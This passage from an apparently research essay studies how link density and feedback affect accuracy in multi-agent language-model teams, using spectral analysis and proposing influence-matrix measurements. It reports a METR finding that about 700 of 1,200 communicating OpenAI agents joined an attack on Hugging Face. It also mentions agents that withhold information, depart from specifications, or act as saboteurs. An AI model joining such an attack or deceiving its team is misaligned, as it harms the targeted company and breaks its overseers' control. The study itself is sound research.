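Each prediction uses one property of M. The spectral radius should indicate how much error builds up. The spectral gap, the difference between the two largest absolute eigenvalues, should indicate how fast the agents agree. The condition number, the ratio of the most to the least that M can stretch a pattern, should indicate how sensitive the team is to a disturbance. The table shows each prediction beside the average result of 100 trials.

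| | Chain | Mesh | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted error (spectral radius) | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Measured total error | 2,094 | 1,241 | 1,184 |
| Predicted speed of agreement (spectral gap) | 0 | 9.23 | 9.00 |
| Measured change in disagreement per step | +0.27 | −1.66 | −3.44 |
| Predicted sensitivity (condition number) | 9.95 | 13.0 | 28.6 |
| Measured change after a disturbance | 238 | 247 | 444 |

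According to the paper, the ranking reversed because the star and the mesh combine four agents' proposals, which halves the random errors, since independent errors partly cancel. If so, the chain's total error should be twice that of the others. It was about 1.7 times the mesh's and 1.8 times the star's. The star and the mesh also called the model at least five times as often as the chain, so the teams differed in more than their links.

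The star team reached agreement fastest, although the calculation predicted that the mesh would. The mesh's results varied so widely that this order is uncertain. The condition number ranked the three teams correctly for sensitivity, but a random ranking would be right one time in six. The chain and the mesh differed in sensitivity by only 9, with a standard error of about 27, so the only clear result is that the star was more sensitive than the other two.

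The spectral radius could not have shown an effect of density anyway. When every agent's weights add up to 1, P has a spectral radius of 1 for a ring, a star or a complete graph, so M has a spectral radius of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. This fixed total is the same fixed budget as before, but here it is an assumption. The experiment did not measure whether real agents divide their attention this way.

### Five explanations for the same decline

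If a team becomes less accurate when it changes from a ring to a fully connected group, at least five explanations are possible, and each requires a different measurement.

| Explanation | What goes wrong | Measurement that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Context overload | Agents overlook useful information in long contexts | Keep the ring, but add irrelevant text to its messages |
| Cost | Discussion uses up the budget for the task | Give each agent a fixed budget for its own work, separate from messages |
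| Conformity | Agents drop correct answers because others disagree | Record each answer before and after the agent reads the others |
| Lost independence | Agents make the same mistakes, so a vote corrects fewer of them | Compare how strongly errors correlate before and after discussion |
| Growing feedback | A small change comes back larger in each round | Change one message slightly and follow the effect over several rounds |

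Lost independence, which is easy to confuse with conformity, can make a team less accurate even when no individual agent becomes less accurate. If five agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. If four of them copy the fifth, each agent is still right 70% of the time, but the accuracy of the vote falls to 70%.

The best evidence for context overload comes from agents that exchanged no messages with teammates. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) analysed 600 records of agents that searched the web and then opened some of the pages they found. An agent that found four times as many sources used only 2.3 times as many.

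Hard questions might lead an agent to search more and also make sources harder to use, so the study by He compared sources that agents had a similar number of remaining chances to open. Among sources with three to six chances left, agents opened 8.0% of those that arrived when the context held 5 to 15 others, but only 1.8% of those that arrived when it held more than 250. Useful information can therefore get lost in a crowded context even without feedback between agents.

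In the data from He, a source's chance of being used was inversely proportional to the number of sources raised to the power 0.34. If messages from neighbours worked the same way, doubling an agent's neighbours would weaken each link by 21% but raise the total influence on the agent by 58%. With links of fixed strength, the total would double, and with a fixed budget it would not change. Applying this result to teams is only a guess, because a list of web pages differs from a discussion. The model from He also implies that dividing the sources among several agents would not recover the lost ones, since each extra layer of summaries loses more.

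In trials by Kim and colleagues, teams of agents took more turns than a single agent, which left them fewer tokens, the small units of text that language models process, for each turn. Each trial used an average of 4,800 tokens. A single agent took 7.2 turns, which leaves about 670 tokens per turn. Decentralised teams took 26.1 turns, with about 180 tokens per turn, and hybrid teams took 44.3, with about 110. Extrapolating to ten agents, Kim and colleagues predict 157 turns, which would leave about 30 tokens per turn. Agents with so few tokens per turn would perform badly whether or not their discussion was stable.

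Ebrahimi and colleagues provide a small comparison of answers before and after discussion, which gives some evidence about conformity. A single agent solved 32% of 50 programming problems before it communicated with a team that included saboteurs, and 16% afterwards. The result was the same in a chain and in a random network. Discussion lowered performance, but the figures do not suggest that a denser network lowered it further. They also show only the net change, so we cannot tell how many correct answers the agents dropped or how many wrong ones they fixed.

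The evidence on lost independence is also indirect. Kim and colleagues measured how similar agents' outputs were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Decentralised teams scored 0.50, but independent teams scored 0.48, so most of the similarity arose without contact between agents. Scores above 0.50 were associated with lower success, but the correlation of −0.136 accounts for less than 2% of the variation. Agents can also produce similar outputs because they are all correct, so similarity doesn't show that they share errors.

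Many failures in ordinary runs do not look like growing feedback. In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 851 records of teams at work. Agents that passed work down a line tended to withhold information or ignore what they had received. Departing from the specification and acting inconsistently with their own reasoning were more common among agents that shared a pool of messages.

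These differences may partly reflect the software frameworks, since each tends to use its own arrangement of agents. Liu and colleagues found a qualitatively similar pattern in 408 runs within a single framework, though their categories describe how the agents were arranged, not how densely they were linked.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 on the attack by OpenAI agents on the company Hugging Face the month before. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. This case does not settle the question either, because without a comparison with less connected agents, we cannot tell whether the density of connections caused the attack.

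### Whether May's premises hold

May's result concerns parts that influence one another repeatedly around an equilibrium. It does not apply to a team whose agents each run once, in a fixed order. However many links such a team has, they form no loop, so no message returns to its sender.

This is true even of some teams that researchers call fully connected. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Communication through Attention Steering with Context Relevance* (2026), the agents of a "complete graph" run once, in an order set by one-way links, and a final agent combines what the earlier ones wrote. The paper also describes a form of debate in which every agent reads all the answers from the previous round. An argument can then return in altered form to the agent that made it, so feedback is possible.

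Extra links can still enlarge an error in a single pass. Suppose each agent takes on half of the error in every message it reads, and the first agent makes an error of 1. In a chain, the next three agents have errors of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. If each agent instead reads everything written before it, their errors are 0.5, 0.75 and 1.125, and every later error is 1.5 times the previous one. The team is still stable, because all the eigenvalues of the matrix of links are zero and the growth stops at the last agent.

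A debate between agents can reach something like an equilibrium, where their answers stop changing from round to round. Language models generate text partly at random, so the wording would still vary, but averages over many runs would be steady. A team writing a program has no obvious equilibrium, because each step adds new material to the context.

Analysing local stability also requires a quantity that can change by arbitrarily small amounts, such as the probability that an agent assigns to the answer "B", rather than a discrete choice such as the answer itself.

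It is less certain that agents have damping, meaning that an agent's view returns to where it was once the others stop influencing it. In the codeword trials of Xie and colleagues, agents that had started to repeat the word hardly ever stopped, which suggests almost no damping. An agent that checks a reliable source again in every round has more damping, because each check moves its answer back towards the source. To measure damping, researchers could alter an agent's last answer, cut the agent off from the others and ask it again. If agents keep all of their own error and also take on part of their neighbours' errors, any reinforcing loop will make the error grow.

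May's formula would rarely fit even a debate with an equilibrium, damping and feedback, because it assumes many parts and influences that cancel on average. Kim and colleagues tested teams of at most nine agents, and agents that adopt one another's claims mostly reinforce one another. It is better to measure the team's own influence matrix and calculate its spectral radius.

### Measuring the influence of one agent on another

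Niu and colleagues recommend estimating the influence between each pair of agents on claims that arise naturally in their work. One way to do this needs no access to the inside of the language model:

1. In every round, ask each agent for a number, such as the probability that a claim is true.
2. Let the discussion run until the average answers settle, and save every agent's context.
3. Restart from the saved contexts many times, and average each agent's next answer.
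4. Restart again with one change. If agent j had said 60%, make its last message say 65% wherever it appears, including in agent j's own context.
5. Divide the change in agent i's average answer by the 5 points that were added. The result is the entry in row i and column j.
6. Repeat this for every agent j.

If agent i's average answer moves from 50% to 51%, the entry is 0.2. An agent's entry for itself measures how much of its own change it keeps.

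Suppose five agents each assign a probability to an answer. Each round, an agent keeps 0.3 of any change in its own probability and takes on 0.2 of any change in each neighbour's. In a ring, the spectral radius is 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.7, so small changes fade. If every agent is linked to every other, it is 0.3 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.1, and a shared change grows by 10% per round. Probabilities must stay between 0% and 100%, so the growth must eventually stop, perhaps with every agent nearly certain of the same answer. This would make the team less accurate only if that answer were wrong.

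The measurement needs many runs because agents' answers vary randomly. If an agent's answers vary by about 10 points from run to run, estimating an entry to within about 0.1 using a change of 5 points takes about 800 runs per version, or 24,000 answers for five agents. A change of 20 points would need only 1,500 answers, but the response may not stay proportional for a change that large. Repeating part of the experiment with changes of different sizes would test this.

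The disturbance test in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* comes closest to this procedure. It added 15 to the number in the record and compared the final results. It did not show which links carried the change. The model's output was also partly random, so two undisturbed runs would have differed too, and part of the measured sensitivity may be ordinary variation.

Researchers can also use an influence matrix to predict how a change should develop over the following rounds, then check the prediction by letting the discussion continue. They would need to do this in both sparse and dense teams, keeping the model, questions and amount of text the same. If accuracy falls while the spectral radius stays below 1 and small changes keep fading, growing feedback is not the cause.

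If accuracy starts to fall at the density where the spectral radius passes 1, a further test could remove the feedback but keep the messages. Each agent would read messages from a separate team working on the same question, so nothing it wrote could return to it. If accuracy then recovered, feedback would explain the drop better than context overload or a limited budget, because the agents would have as much to read and the same budget as before.
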